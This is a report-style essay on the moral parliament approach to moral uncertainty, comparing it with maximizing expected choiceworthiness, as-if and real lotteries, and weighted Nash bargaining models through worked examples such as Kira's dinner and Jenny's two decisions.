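# The moral parliament applied to divergent human values

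## What a moral parliament is

A moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which rival moral views hold seats in proportion to their weight. Delegates for each view bargain, trade support and vote, and whoever imagined the assembly then does what it decided. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the idea in January 2009, in a blog post that drew on work with his colleague Toby Ord. He meant it for a single person who does not know which moral theory is correct. Other writers have since applied it to deciding what to do when many people hold conflicting values.

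### Uncertainty about morality itself

Most everyday uncertainty is about facts, such as whether it will rain. Moral uncertainty can remain even when someone knows all the relevant facts. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do either way, but she does not know whether eating out is morally permissible because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

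A person's credence in a moral theory is the probability she gives to its being correct. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is how strong the reasons for choosing it are if that theory is true. The problem is how to use credences and choiceworthiness to make a decision.

Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that there is a problem of how to act under moral uncertainty. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the moral truth, not on her beliefs about it. Harman argues that ignorance of basic moral principles does not excuse wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reviews their arguments. The usual reply is that people have to act before anyone has found the moral truth, and that a person who does what she believes is right acts better in some respect than one who does what she believes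 is wrong.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use the example of ordering dinner to compare the proposed rules. Kira can have pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. The pie would benefit her most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views.

| Moral view | Kira's credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
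| Only human welfare counts | 40% | permissible | wrong | wrong |
| Vertebrate welfare counts, clams do not | 30% | wrong | permissible | wrong |
| The welfare of all animals counts | 10% | wrong | wrong | permissible |
| Eating pork is always forbidden | 20% | wrong | permissible | permissible |

Under the simplest rule, called "my favorite theory," a person acts on the theory in which she has the highest credence, so Kira orders the pie even though she thinks doing so is 60% likely to be wrong. The main objection is that the result depends on how theories are counted. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, and 10% in egoism, the view that each person should pursue only their own good. If utilitarianism is divided into ten slightly different versions that she finds equally plausible, each has 9%, so egoism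 becomes her favorite and she must act on it even when she is 90% sure the act is wrong.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman tried to repair the rule in 2014 by treating two theories as one only if the person is certain they will never disagree about a case. MacAskill and colleagues answer that this divides theories so finely that a real person's favorite would hold only a tiny share of her credence. Gustafsson has since given up the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he did so because the rule can lead a person to make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory she has any credence in, than another series she could have chosen.

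My favorite option avoids the counting problem. A person adds up her credence across theories and picks the act most likely to be permissible, so it makes no difference how finely she divides utilitarianism. Kira orders the linguine, which she thinks is 50% likely to be permissible (30% plus 20%). But the rule ignores how serious a wrong would be. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who is evenly divided on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her three options are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both. My favorite option rules out the third because it is certain to be wrong, which leaves Susan with an even chance of doing something extremely wrong. Most readers will think she should choose the third option.

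That verdict suggests a rule that accounts for how much is at stake as well as how likely each theory is. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory, adds up the results, and selects the option with the highest total. It follows the standard way of handling uncertainty about facts, and it has had more sustained support than any rival. Kira's example gives no numbers to average, but Newberry and Ord think MEC would plausibly have her choose the lentil curry, the only dish that involves no slaughtered animal.

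MEC has two well-known difficulties. One is domination by theories that set very high stakes. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can tell a lie that mildly harms one person and saves ten lives. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which the lie scores +9.99 and silence scores 0. He has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which no lie is ever permissible. If the absolutist score for lying is minus infinity, the average is minus infinity too, and Doug must let ten people die. A finite score of minus 1,000 also rules out the lie, because 0.99 × 9.99 adds only about 9.89 while 0.01 × 1,000 subtracts 10. The book's main reply is that the same thing happens with uncertainty about facts (a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven, say), so whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it here. That is a fair point, but it doesn't solve the problem.

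The other difficulty is that the averaging needs a common scale. Suppose someone is equally divided between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing, and could kill one person to save five. To apply MEC, she must know whether four extra deaths matter more or less under utilitarianism than one killing matters under the ban. There is no generally accepted way to make that comparison, and some philosophers think it makes no sense.

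### Bostrom's proposal

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, started from a puzzle of this kind. Suppose an act adds 5 units to total happiness but lowers average happiness by 2, which can happen when someone creates a new person who is happy but less happy than those already alive. What should a person do if they have some credence in total utilitarianism and the rest in average utilitarianism? Bostrom had no general answer and offered the picture of a parliament instead.

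In a moral parliament, a person assigns a probability to each of several mutually exclusive moral theories, and each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. In Bostrom's refinement, the delegates bargain as though a lottery weighted by votes would settle the matter, although the option with the most votes wins.

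Bostrom's illustration gives 10% probability to total utilitarianism and 90% to egoism. Under "my favorite theory", which follows only the most probable theory, egoism would win every time. In the parliament, the ninety egoist delegates mostly get their way, but the ten utilitarians can trade their votes on matters they care little about for support on the few they care about most. Bostrom guesses the result would be a person who gives part of their income to research on existential risks (dangers that could end humanity or ruin its future) and otherwise lives completely selfishly. The utilitarian delegates would much prefer that to a one-in-ten say over everything, and the egoists lose only some money.

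He called the model "a kind of metaphor" that was not literally correct and was "a bit under-determined". It doesn't specify who proposes motions, what voting rule applies, what happens if negotiations fail, or how many decisions the delegates face at once. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, also called the model under-specified and invited readers to work out a formal version together.

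Newberry and Ord credit Bostrom with first suggesting the moral parliament in 2006 and describe their own 2021 report as the first to set it down formally. However, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) had already presented a full mathematical model in which moral theories bargain, though it has no delegates and no vote. Newberry and Ord concede that their own version is not completely specified.

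They also argue that the parliament escapes the objections to all three simple rules. Delegates vote as individuals, so ninety utilitarians cast ninety votes whether they form one party or ten. Delegates can use their influence on the issues they care about most, so stakes matter to some degree. The theories don't need a common scale, because each theory's power depends only on its credence. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls this last idea Proportional Say. A theory that treats every choice as a catastrophe gets no extra seats for doing so, so a theory in which Doug has only 1% credence would not control his decisions.

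Kira's case shows that predicting a parliament's decision still takes a lot of judgment. Her parliament has 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates for the four views in the table. Newberry and Ord expect it to settle on lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to curry, while sixty object to the pie and ten to the linguine with clams. They may be right, but fifty delegates find the linguine permissible, and the forty who want the pie prefer linguine to curry. The ten who object to the clams have a strong reason to bargain, but little to offer in a vote about one dinner.

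Newberry and Ord recognize this general problem. If delegates meet over a single choice, they have nothing else to trade, but if they meet once to settle every choice in a person's life, they can trade across everything and nobody could work out what they would decide. Newberry and Ord advise convening the parliament where common sense suggests it, for choices with real moral stakes and reasonably clear options. Majority votes can also form a cycle. Suppose three theories each have a third of the seats and rank the options, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. MEC has its own problems, but it avoids such cycles once the theories share a scale.

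### Utility, Pareto improvements and bargaining

The parliament depends heavily on delegates striking deals, so it draws on the economics of bargaining. The field's founding paper, *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), gives an example of two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. Each object has a utility for each of them, a number for how much that person wants it. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack.

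If they swap the book for the pen, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. Economists call this a Pareto improvement because at least one party is better off and nobody is worse off. Both gain more from a larger trade, in which Bill gives his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

Suppose instead that Bill keeps the ball and the rest of the trade goes ahead. Bill then gains 14 and Jack gains 4. Both men still do better than with no trade, but Bill prefers this version and Jack prefers the original, so neither version is a Pareto improvement on the other. This is a bargaining problem, in which more than one deal would leave everyone better off than no deal and the parties disagree about which to take. Nash derived a rule that picks the original trade, in which Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The disagreement point is what each side has if talks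 fail, which here is the goods each man started with.

Utilities in this sense have no common unit. Doubling all of Bill's numbers would not change the preferences they represent, so it is meaningless to say that Bill wants the pen ten times as much as Jack does. This is why bargaining looked promising to people who lacked the common scale that MEC requires. In the model of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, moral theories take the place of Bill and Jack, each with its own scale of choiceworthiness. They acknowledge that bargaining between theories is a metaphor and that it fails in one respect. Bill and Jack keep their own goods if they fail to agree, but nobody can observe what utilitarianism and egoism would each be left with, so the modeler has to choose.

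### One uncertain person, many people who disagree

Seats in the parliament can stand for one person's credences, as in Bostrom's version, or for people, in which case a value system usually gets seats according to how many people hold it. The two uses are easy to confuse. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which considers the parliament as a way to steer AI systems, describes a simulated assembly of stakeholders with different values and, within a few sentences, a parliament with 40% of delegates allotted to utilitarianism, 30% to Kantianism and 30% to virtue ethics according to how likely people think each is to be true.

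The arithmetic is the same, but the justification differs. A theory with 5% of Kira's credence has few delegates because she thinks it is probably false. A community that makes up 5% of a country has few delegates because it is small, and its values may be as sound as anyone's. Theories also have no welfare of their own. If Kira's parliament always outvotes the delegates who oppose pork, the only person who may have lost anything is Kira, who may have done wrong. When a majority always outvotes a minority of real people, those people lose out. Real people can also lie about what they want, find out how the voting works, or refuse to take part, while imaginary delegates do these things only if someone stipulates it.

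The second use avoids one objection to the first. If Weatherson and Harman are right, Kira's credences have no bearing on what she ought to order, so a parliament built from them serves no purpose. But four housemates who hold the four views in the table and have only one pot to cook in still have to agree on dinner.

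## The as-if lottery and how it changes bargaining

In an ordinary parliament, a bloc that holds 51 of 100 seats wins every motion. It has no need to bargain, so the other 49 delegates may have no more influence than a single delegate would. A moral parliament run this way would work much like "my favorite theory" whenever one theory had more than half of a person's credence. Bostrom proposed the as-if lottery to remove this "artificial 50% threshold." Under it, delegates bargain as though votes gave only a chance of winning. He described the idea in only a few lines in parentheses, and Newberry and Ord later spelled out the voting rule behind it.

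### Proportional chances voting

Under proportional chances voting, delegates negotiate before they vote on each motion. They may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, add a new option, or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote, and an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.

The simplest way to run such a lottery is to put all the ballots in a box and draw one. Amar (1984) called this method "lottery voting" and described it as a thought experiment about electing legislators. A candidate with 60% of the votes in a district would have a 60% chance of winning the seat. Theorists also call the method random dictatorship, because one randomly chosen voter decides the outcome. Some AI researchers use it as a standard for training AI systems.

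Newberry and Ord accept that the arithmetic is the same but think the word "dictator" is misleading. It suggests that one voter gets exactly what they want, whereas a delegate in a moral parliament may have voted for a compromise after bargaining. Voters in a random dictatorship could also negotiate before the draw, so it seems best to treat the two as one rule, used with or without bargaining.

The lottery gives a majority a reason to bargain. Under majority rule, 55 of 100 delegates can ignore the other 45. In a lottery, each of those 45 votes adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of a result the majority doesn't want, so the majority should be willing to make concessions to win those votes.

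In an example invented for this report, one bloc has 55 seats and another has 45. Each bloc scores three options on its own scale, from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best.

| Option | Value to the 55 | Value to the 45 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C (a compromise) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Under majority rule, the 55 choose A. They get 1 and the 45 get 0. In a lottery where each bloc votes for its favorite, A has a 55% chance of winning and B has a 45% chance, so the larger bloc expects 0.55 and the smaller bloc expects 0.45. Both would rather have C, which gives each bloc 0.7 for certain. Each bloc compares only its own numbers, so the deal does not require a common scale for the two blocs' values. The Nash solution also selects C if the lottery is the disagreement point.

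But the two blocs must be able to rely on each other. The next table shows what each bloc expects if it keeps or breaks a promise to vote for C, with the larger bloc's figure first.

| | The 45 vote for C | The 45 vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| The 55 vote for C | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.385 and 0.835 |
| The 55 vote for A | 0.865 and 0.315 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

Each bloc does better by voting for its own favorite, whatever the other does. If both do, they end up with 0.55 and 0.45, which is worse for both than keeping the deal. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, point out more generally that drawing a random ballot gives voters no reason to vote for a compromise, even if it is everyone's second choice. Newberry and Ord allow delegates to make deals but don't explain what makes them keep their word, though in an imaginary parliament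 one can assume that they do.

Real voters need a rule that makes it safe to compromise. In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) proposed that each voter fill in two ballots, one for an acceptable consensus and one for a favorite. If every consensus ballot names the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, someone draws one of the favorite ballots at random, and the option it names wins.

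In their example, six people in a group of ten favor A, four favor B, and everyone likes C almost as much as their favorite. If the group falls back on majority rule when it fails to agree, the six have a reason to block C because they will then get A. If it falls back on the random draw, blocking C gives them a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, and they would rather have C. Nobody can exploit anyone else's concession, because a single refusal sends the whole group back to the lottery.

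That also means one stubborn voter can prevent a consensus. The method in the 2024 paper, Maximal Partial Consensus, avoids this problem by letting voters make conditional promises. A voter who rates an option at 13 out of 100 approves it only if fewer than 13% of voters don't. Once these conditions have determined who approves what, someone draws a ballot at random, and the winner is the most widely approved option among those approved on that ballot.

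### Taking the option with the most votes

A real lottery sometimes selects an option that almost nobody wants. A theory with 1% of a person's credence would have a 1% chance of deciding what they do, however terrible its choice is according to the other theories. Newberry and Ord concede that a lottery that seems fair beforehand may seem much less so after an option that nearly everyone shunned has won. Bostrom wanted to avoid "the cost of the randomization" more generally. In their solution, delegates negotiate and vote as if the lottery were real, but the person then does whatever received the most votes. In the example above, C receives all 100 votes and wins under either procedure.

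Bargaining fails if the compromise, C, is worth only 0.5 to each bloc. The 55 expect 0.55 from the lottery, so they refuse C. Splitting the votes doesn't help, because the two blocs' values add up to 1 for all three options, so any mixture that gives the larger bloc more than 0.55 must give the smaller bloc less than 0.45. The 55 therefore vote for A, the 45 vote for B, and A wins because it has the most votes. The smaller bloc expected 0.45 and gets 0, as it would under majority rule.

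Now suppose C is worth 0.52 to each bloc. The 55 still won't accept C outright, but both blocs gain if 90 delegates vote for C and 10 vote for A. The larger bloc then expects 0.568 (0.9 × 0.52 + 0.1) and the smaller bloc expects 0.468. C wins with the most votes, so raising its value by 0.02 has raised the smaller bloc's result from 0 to 0.52. There is still a 50% threshold, but it now applies to the value of the compromise instead of a bloc's share of the seats.

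This version of the example also illustrates an advantage that Newberry and Ord claim for the moral parliament over maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). If the two scales were comparable, MEC would score A at 0.55 and C at 0.52, and so select A. It would select C only if neither theory had more than 52% of the person's credence. Newberry and Ord argue that MEC therefore tends toward extreme options, and that people intuitively prefer an option that is tolerable under every theory to one that is barely conscionable under some theory.

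A deal can leave one side worse off than if it had refused to bargain. A commenter on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* described two theories with equal weight and a compromise, C, that gives the first theory 90% of what it wants and the second theory 40%. A lottery with a two-thirds chance of C and a one-third chance of A, the second theory's favorite, would give each theory 60%, which is better than the 50% each would expect from an even chance of getting everything or nothing. But if two thirds of the delegates vote for C and the person takes the winner, the second theory gets 40%, less than the 50% it would have expected with no deal.

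In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves considers someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than not eating it, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. In her model, the theories bargain with the lottery as their disagreement point. With only two options, there is no compromise to find, so the model recommends eating meat with 90% probability. Over 1,000 separate dinners, that would mean about 100 without meat, whereas a person using the as-if lottery would eat meat at all 1,000.

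Another commenter in the *Polymath-style attack* discussion noticed the same problem. In a vote between two options, a small minority would never get its way, however strongly anyone felt, although it wouldn't know this. The parliament therefore ignores the stakes in these cases, even though one reason for preferring it to "my favorite option" was that it takes some account of them.

The as-if lottery may also fail to protect a minority's seats. A participant in two Boston workshops described an AI that takes its values from a parliament and is building a more powerful successor. If someone proposes giving the successor only some of the current value systems, delegates for the included systems will vote for the proposal and the rest will vote against it. A large enough coalition could therefore shut everyone else out permanently. Another commenter replied that belief in the lottery might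 help, since delegates who don't yet know which exclusions will be proposed have a reason to agree in advance to reject them all. But the commenter also thought that some delegates would refuse such an agreement if they expected a chance to exclude their opponents first.

### What the lottery does to Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord predict that Kira's parliament would choose the lentil curry, partly because the delegates expect a lottery. That expectation gives the ten delegates who care about all animals an incentive to persuade others not to vote for linguine. Every delegate except the forty who care only about human welfare has a similar incentive to persuade others not to vote for the pie.

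But an incentive to persuade is not enough to produce a deal. The forty rank the curry last, so any lottery is at least as good for them as certain curry, and they have no reason to agree to the curry. Without a deal, the thirty who care about vertebrates vote for linguine and the ten vote for curry, while the twenty who oppose only pork like both equally. Here are four ways the vote could go.

| How the delegates vote | Pie | Linguine | Curry | Most votes |
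|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal; the twenty choose linguine | 40 | 50 | 10 | Linguine |
| No deal; the twenty choose curry | 40 | 30 | 30 | Pie |
| Everyone but the ten agrees on linguine | 0 | 90 | 10 | Linguine |
| The sixty who oppose the pie agree on curry | 40 | 0 | 60 | Curry |

In the second row, Kira eats the pie, which 60 of her 100 delegates consider wrong. Under an ordinary vote, those 60 would unite to prevent this. But they believe the lottery is real, and it gives the pie a 40% chance however they divide their own votes. The as-if lottery therefore removes the usual reason to form a coalition against the leading option.

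The curry needs the votes of the thirty vertebrate delegates. They would lose little by switching to it, because they think its only drawback is that Kira would enjoy it less. But they would get nothing in return, because the ten and the twenty were never going to vote for the pie.

A deal on linguine is easier to explain. The twenty can offer to vote for linguine if the forty do the same instead of voting for pie. Suppose the pie is worth 1 to the forty, the curry 0, and the linguine something in between. If the twenty would otherwise vote for curry, the forty expect 0.4 plus 0.3 times the value of the linguine. With the deal, they expect 0.9 times its value. They gain if the linguine is worth more than about 0.67, which is plausible if Kira likes it nearly as much as the pie. The thirty and the twenty gain too.

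Newberry and Ord say that the example lacks the detail for a formal verdict, and a parliament that settled many dinners at once might choose the curry after some vote trading. For this one dinner, though, their verdict doesn't follow from the delegates' incentives and seems to come from the thought that the best option is one nobody strongly minds.

### Is it a problem that the delegates are wrong?

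When C is worth 0.7 to each bloc, the larger bloc gives up 0.3 that it could have had by outvoting the smaller one. It does so only because it falsely believes that the option with the most votes might lose. If the 55 knew that this option always wins, they would vote for A.

The false belief can also hurt the minority. Suppose C is worth 0.56 to the bloc of 55 and 0.44 to the bloc of 45. The larger bloc would accept C, but the smaller bloc turns it down because it expects 0.45 from the lottery. A then wins, and the smaller bloc gets 0. If the smaller bloc had known how the parliament worked, it would have accepted C.

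Newberry and Ord acknowledge that delegates in a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but they reply that the moral parliament is imaginary, so "we are free to stipulate their ignorance." They add that one could assume away other problems in the same way, such as the incentive to vote insincerely that most voting systems create. Bostrom took a similar view in a comment, listing the fake lottery among the ways the imaginary parliament should differ from real ones, along with delegates not blackmailing each other.

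This is a good answer to the complaint that the delegates have been treated unfairly, since there are no delegates, but it doesn't explain why Kira should care what a misinformed parliament would decide. Bargaining is attractive because it leads to a result that each theory has a reason to accept. Here, each theory would have that reason only if the lottery were real.

A defender could say that the lottery is just a way for Kira to calculate what deal the delegates would reach if each theory's bargaining power equaled its credence. That seems reasonable when they would reach a deal. When they wouldn't, Kira does whatever the largest group of delegates wants, so the theories' supposedly proportional power makes no difference to what she does.

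Attempts to fix this tend to involve more deception. One commenter in the *Polymath-style attack* discussion suggested adding "dummy bills" that nobody would carry out. The delegates wouldn't know which bills were fake, so a minority with strong feelings about the one real decision could trade its votes on the fake bills for support on the real one. The commenter admitted that this was "quite ugly." Another suggested giving delegates a kind of amnesia, so that they would think each vote on an issue was the first.

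The alternative is to run the lottery for real. If C is worth 0.7 to each bloc, delegates who know the rules and can rely on each other's promises will still choose it, so a good compromise does not require deceiving anyone. The real and as-if lotteries differ mostly when there is no such compromise. If C is worth 0.5, the real lottery gives the smaller bloc a 45% chance of B, which is its only protection, while Bostrom's as-if lottery gives it nothing.

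Running the lottery means sometimes accepting a very unpopular option, which could be a serious drawback for a single important decision. Heitzig and Simmons suggest guarding against dangerous options by excluding those with too little support. Someone would have to choose the cutoff, and views below it would lose their chance of winning.

Heitzig and colleagues simulated almost 3 million group decisions to estimate how much using chance lowers voters' satisfaction. They scored each voter's satisfaction from 0% for their least preferred option to 100% for their favorite. The average was 67% when the option with the most votes won, 61% under Maximal Partial Consensus, and 57% when a random ballot decided. These figures depend on assumptions about what voters want and how they behave, but they suggest that real lotteries lower average satisfaction and that a method that encourages compromise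 can reduce the loss.

Real people would soon learn the rule, so the same researchers also tested whether people who knew how both methods worked would choose one that uses chance. They recruited 616 people online, placed them in groups of five, and had them vote on how to divide money. Each person played eight rounds under plurality voting and eight under Maximal Partial Consensus, then chose a method for two more rounds. Average earnings were similar, at 36.3 points per round under plurality and 35.5 under Maximal Partial Consensus.

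Only 32% chose Maximal Partial Consensus, compared with the 44.8% the researchers predicted if everyone acted rationally in their own interest. People who found the method difficult were less likely to choose it, so some of the shortfall may reflect confusion. But people whose interests more often matched the majority's were also more likely to choose plurality. If the participants had chosen the method by majority vote, plurality would have won easily.

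## Formal models of bargaining between moral theories

Newberry and Ord let delegates strike deals but give no rule for working out which deal they would strike, so their prediction about Kira's dinner is hard to check. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take such a rule from bargaining theory, a weighted version of the one Nash applied to Bill and Jack.

### The weighted Nash solution

To use the formula, a person needs each option's choiceworthiness under each theory, her credence in each theory, and a disagreement point. A theory's gain from an option is the option's choiceworthiness minus that of the disagreement point. With two theories, the score of an option *a* is

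(u₁(a) − u₁(d))^p₁ × (u₂(a) − u₂(d))^p₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the two theories' scales, d is the disagreement point, and p₁ and p₂ are the credences. She picks the option with the highest score, leaving out any option that some theory ranks below the disagreement point. Lotteries between options count as options too.

The credences determine how much each theory's gain affects an option's score. Doubling the gain of a theory in which she has 90% credence raises the score by 87%, while doubling the gain of a theory in which she has 10% credence raises it by only 7%.

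The formula doesn't require the theories to share a common scale. Doubling all of one theory's numbers multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Dividing a theory into identical copies also leaves the ranking unchanged, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

But a theory that regards a decision as trivial then has as much influence as one that regards it as a catastrophe, if she has equal credence in both. A theory on which all options are equally good gains nothing from any of them, so every option scores zero and the formula cannot rank them. Greaves lists this as an open problem. Leaving such a theory out would fix that case, but a theory with a tiny preference would still count in full.

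Nash multiplied the gains because no other rule meets four conditions. First, the units of each party's scale don't affect the result. Second, the parties never settle for an option when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Third, parties in identical positions get identical results. Fourth, removing an option that would have lost doesn't change the winner. The weighted version gives up the third condition, since a theory with more credence should get more.

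The formula also shares a limitation with MEC. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take each theory's scale from how it ranks gambles, assuming it ranks them by their average result. A theory that judges a gamble only by its worst outcome has no such scale, and they don't know how to include it.

### What happens if the theories don't agree

Because the modeler has to choose the disagreement point, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several. One gives every theory the worst outcome available by its own standards. This point may not match any actual option, since no single option need be the worst for every theory. Another is the random-dictator lottery, weighted by credence. The disagreement point could also be an option set from outside the negotiation, such as doing nothing.

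The lottery allows a comparison of the formula with the as-if lottery in the earlier example, where the bloc of 55 wants A, the bloc of 45 wants B, and C is the compromise. The disagreement point is 0.55 for the larger bloc and 0.45 for the smaller one.

| Value of C to each bloc | Weighted Nash solution | Larger bloc expects | Smaller bloc expects | As-if lottery selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | C for certain | 0.70 | 0.70 | C |
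| 0.52 | C with 90% probability, A with 10% | 0.57 | 0.47 | C |
| 0.5 | The original lottery between A and B | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |

In the top row, C gives the larger bloc a gain of 0.15 and the smaller bloc a gain of 0.25, and no other option or lottery scores higher. In the bottom row, no deal is better than the lottery for both blocs, so the formula leaves them with the lottery.

The choice of disagreement point can change the outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that if C is worth 0.7 and the disagreement point is the worst case, the formula selects C for any credence between 30% and 70%. With the lottery as the disagreement point, that range shrinks to roughly 44% to 56%. If the blocs had 60 and 40 seats, the worst-case version would still choose C for certain, while the lottery version would give A a 12% chance. The bloc of 60 expects 0.6 from the lottery, so it has little to lose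 if talks fail and can demand more.

An outside default can have stranger effects. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a theory that scores doing nothing at 0, option A at 201 and option B at 200. She has 1% credence in a theory that scores doing nothing and A at 0, and B at 1. If doing nothing is the disagreement point, the formula selects B for certain. If the first theory's units are millions of lives, she gives up a million lives according to a theory she is 99% sure of, because doing nothing would be even worse by that theory.

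Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore describe their approach as somewhat resistant, but not immune, to fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes controls the decision. Their example is Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects cannot feel anything. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so under MEC even a very small credence that they suffer could commit her to spending nearly all her time and money on them. Under the formula with the worst-case disagreement point, and with only two options, the insects would get at most a share equal to her credence. They do not claim that this result is clearly better, since some philosophers accept MEC's conclusion.

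### One decision or several

The formula can give different answers depending on how many decisions a person puts into it. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny faces two unrelated choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, under which the donation matters most, and common-sense morality, under which not killing matters most. Each cell gives the utilitarian score and then the common-sense score.

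| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If Jenny makes the decisions separately, each has two options and no compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that, with two theories, two options and the worst-case disagreement point, the formula always gives a lottery weighted by credence. Jenny therefore tosses a coin for each decision. The average score is 0 on each theory. But there is a one in four chance that she kills someone and gives the money to homeless people, which scores −9 on both theories.

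If she takes the decisions together, she lets two people die and funds the work on extinction risk. Measured from −10, the worst score available to either theory, this option gives both a gain of 19. Either theory's favorite option gives that theory a gain of 20 and the other a gain of 0, so the product of the gains is 0. The chosen option goes against each theory only on the decision that matters less by its standards, which is the kind of compromise Bostrom hoped delegates would make.

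Newberry and Ord find the same difficulty in their own version of the parliament. When delegates meet over a single choice, they have nothing else to trade, so a person can make a series of choices that every theory ranks below another series available to her. Jenny's unlucky coin tosses are an example.

The majority cycles described earlier can also do this, even without bad luck. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, someone who has A and follows the majority would pay a little to swap it for C, pay again to swap C for B, and pay a third time to swap B for A. She ends up with A again and less money, which is worse under any theory that values the money.

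Settling a whole life's decisions at once would remove both problems, but it is unworkable. Newberry and Ord think that problems like these are nearly unavoidable for any approach that avoids fanaticism. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who showed that every way of handling uncertainty either lets tiny chances of huge payoffs dominate, refuses to let even a huge payoff make up for a slight fall in probability, or produces cycles.

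Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the problem is serious because any grouping of decisions smaller than a whole life seems arbitrary. The basic form of MEC avoids this problem. If the scores in Jenny's table are on a common scale, extinction work scores 9 points higher on average in the money decision, and letting two die scores 9 points higher in the other, whether she considers the decisions together or apart.

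*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) defends a different bargaining model that faces the same problem. It proposes that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny should therefore decide about the killing and the money together, since she can easily do so, but she needn't try to plan the rest of her life, since nobody can decide on a complete life plan now.

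This gives the right answer for Jenny and explains why the bargaining should stop somewhere. But it makes what a person should do depend on what she can foresee. If Jenny had made the other decision a week before learning about the $1 million, she would have tossed the coin and might already have killed someone, even though her values and both sets of options would be the same.

### Compromise, gambles and splitting a budget

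Multiplying gains favors options that are reasonably good under every theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain this by noting that maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. A logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows, so an extra unit counts for more when a theory has gained little. They call the result moral risk aversion.

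In one example, two theories have equal credence and the disagreement point is zero. The first act is worth 2 under theory A and 1 under theory B if a fair coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. The second act is worth 2 under A and 1 under B either way. Both acts average 1.5 across the theories, so MEC treats them as equally good. The formula favors the first act, whose expected value is 1.5 under both theories. That act scores 1.5 (√1.5 × √1.5), while the second scores about 1.41 (√2 × √1).

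This caution covers only uncertainty about morality. A gamble's value under each theory is still its average result, so an act with an even chance of scoring 4 or −1 under both theories is as good as one that is certain to score 1.5 under both. This kind of compromise therefore offers little to someone who wants it in order to avoid disaster.

James is dividing a budget between a charity that fights poverty and one that helps animals, and he is unsure how much animal suffering matters. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that each extra dollar does as much good as the last. If James gives a share s of his money to the poverty charity and has credence p in the theory that favors it, the bargaining score under the worst-case disagreement point is s^p × (1 − s)^(1 − p). This is highest when s equals p, so someone with 70% credence in the poverty theory should give that charity 70% of the money.

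Under MEC, James should give everything to one charity unless the two came out exactly equal. MEC could also support splitting if each charity did less good with each extra dollar, but that reason has nothing to do with moral uncertainty. Many donors feel strongly drawn to splitting, so the formula seems to have an advantage here.

However, the formula rates a lottery in which James gives all his money to the poverty charity with 70% probability and all of it to the animal charity with 30% just as highly, because each theory's expected value is the same under both plans. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin. If thousands of donors tossed coins, the total would be split anyway, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a theory of moral uncertainty should work for one person before anyone considers how many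 people follow it.

Greaves adds that donors are also inclined to split their donations when they are unsure only about facts, such as which of two poverty charities works better. The formula gives no reason to split in that case, so it probably doesn't explain why people want to.

### Is it better than maximizing expected choiceworthiness?

MEC needs a common scale. One can be made by normalizing the theories' scales, which means stretching or shrinking each until the distance between its best and worst options is the same for all theories, or until their scores have equal variance. Normalized MEC is the most relevant rival to the bargaining model because neither relies on a deeper fact about how much one theory's units are worth in another's.

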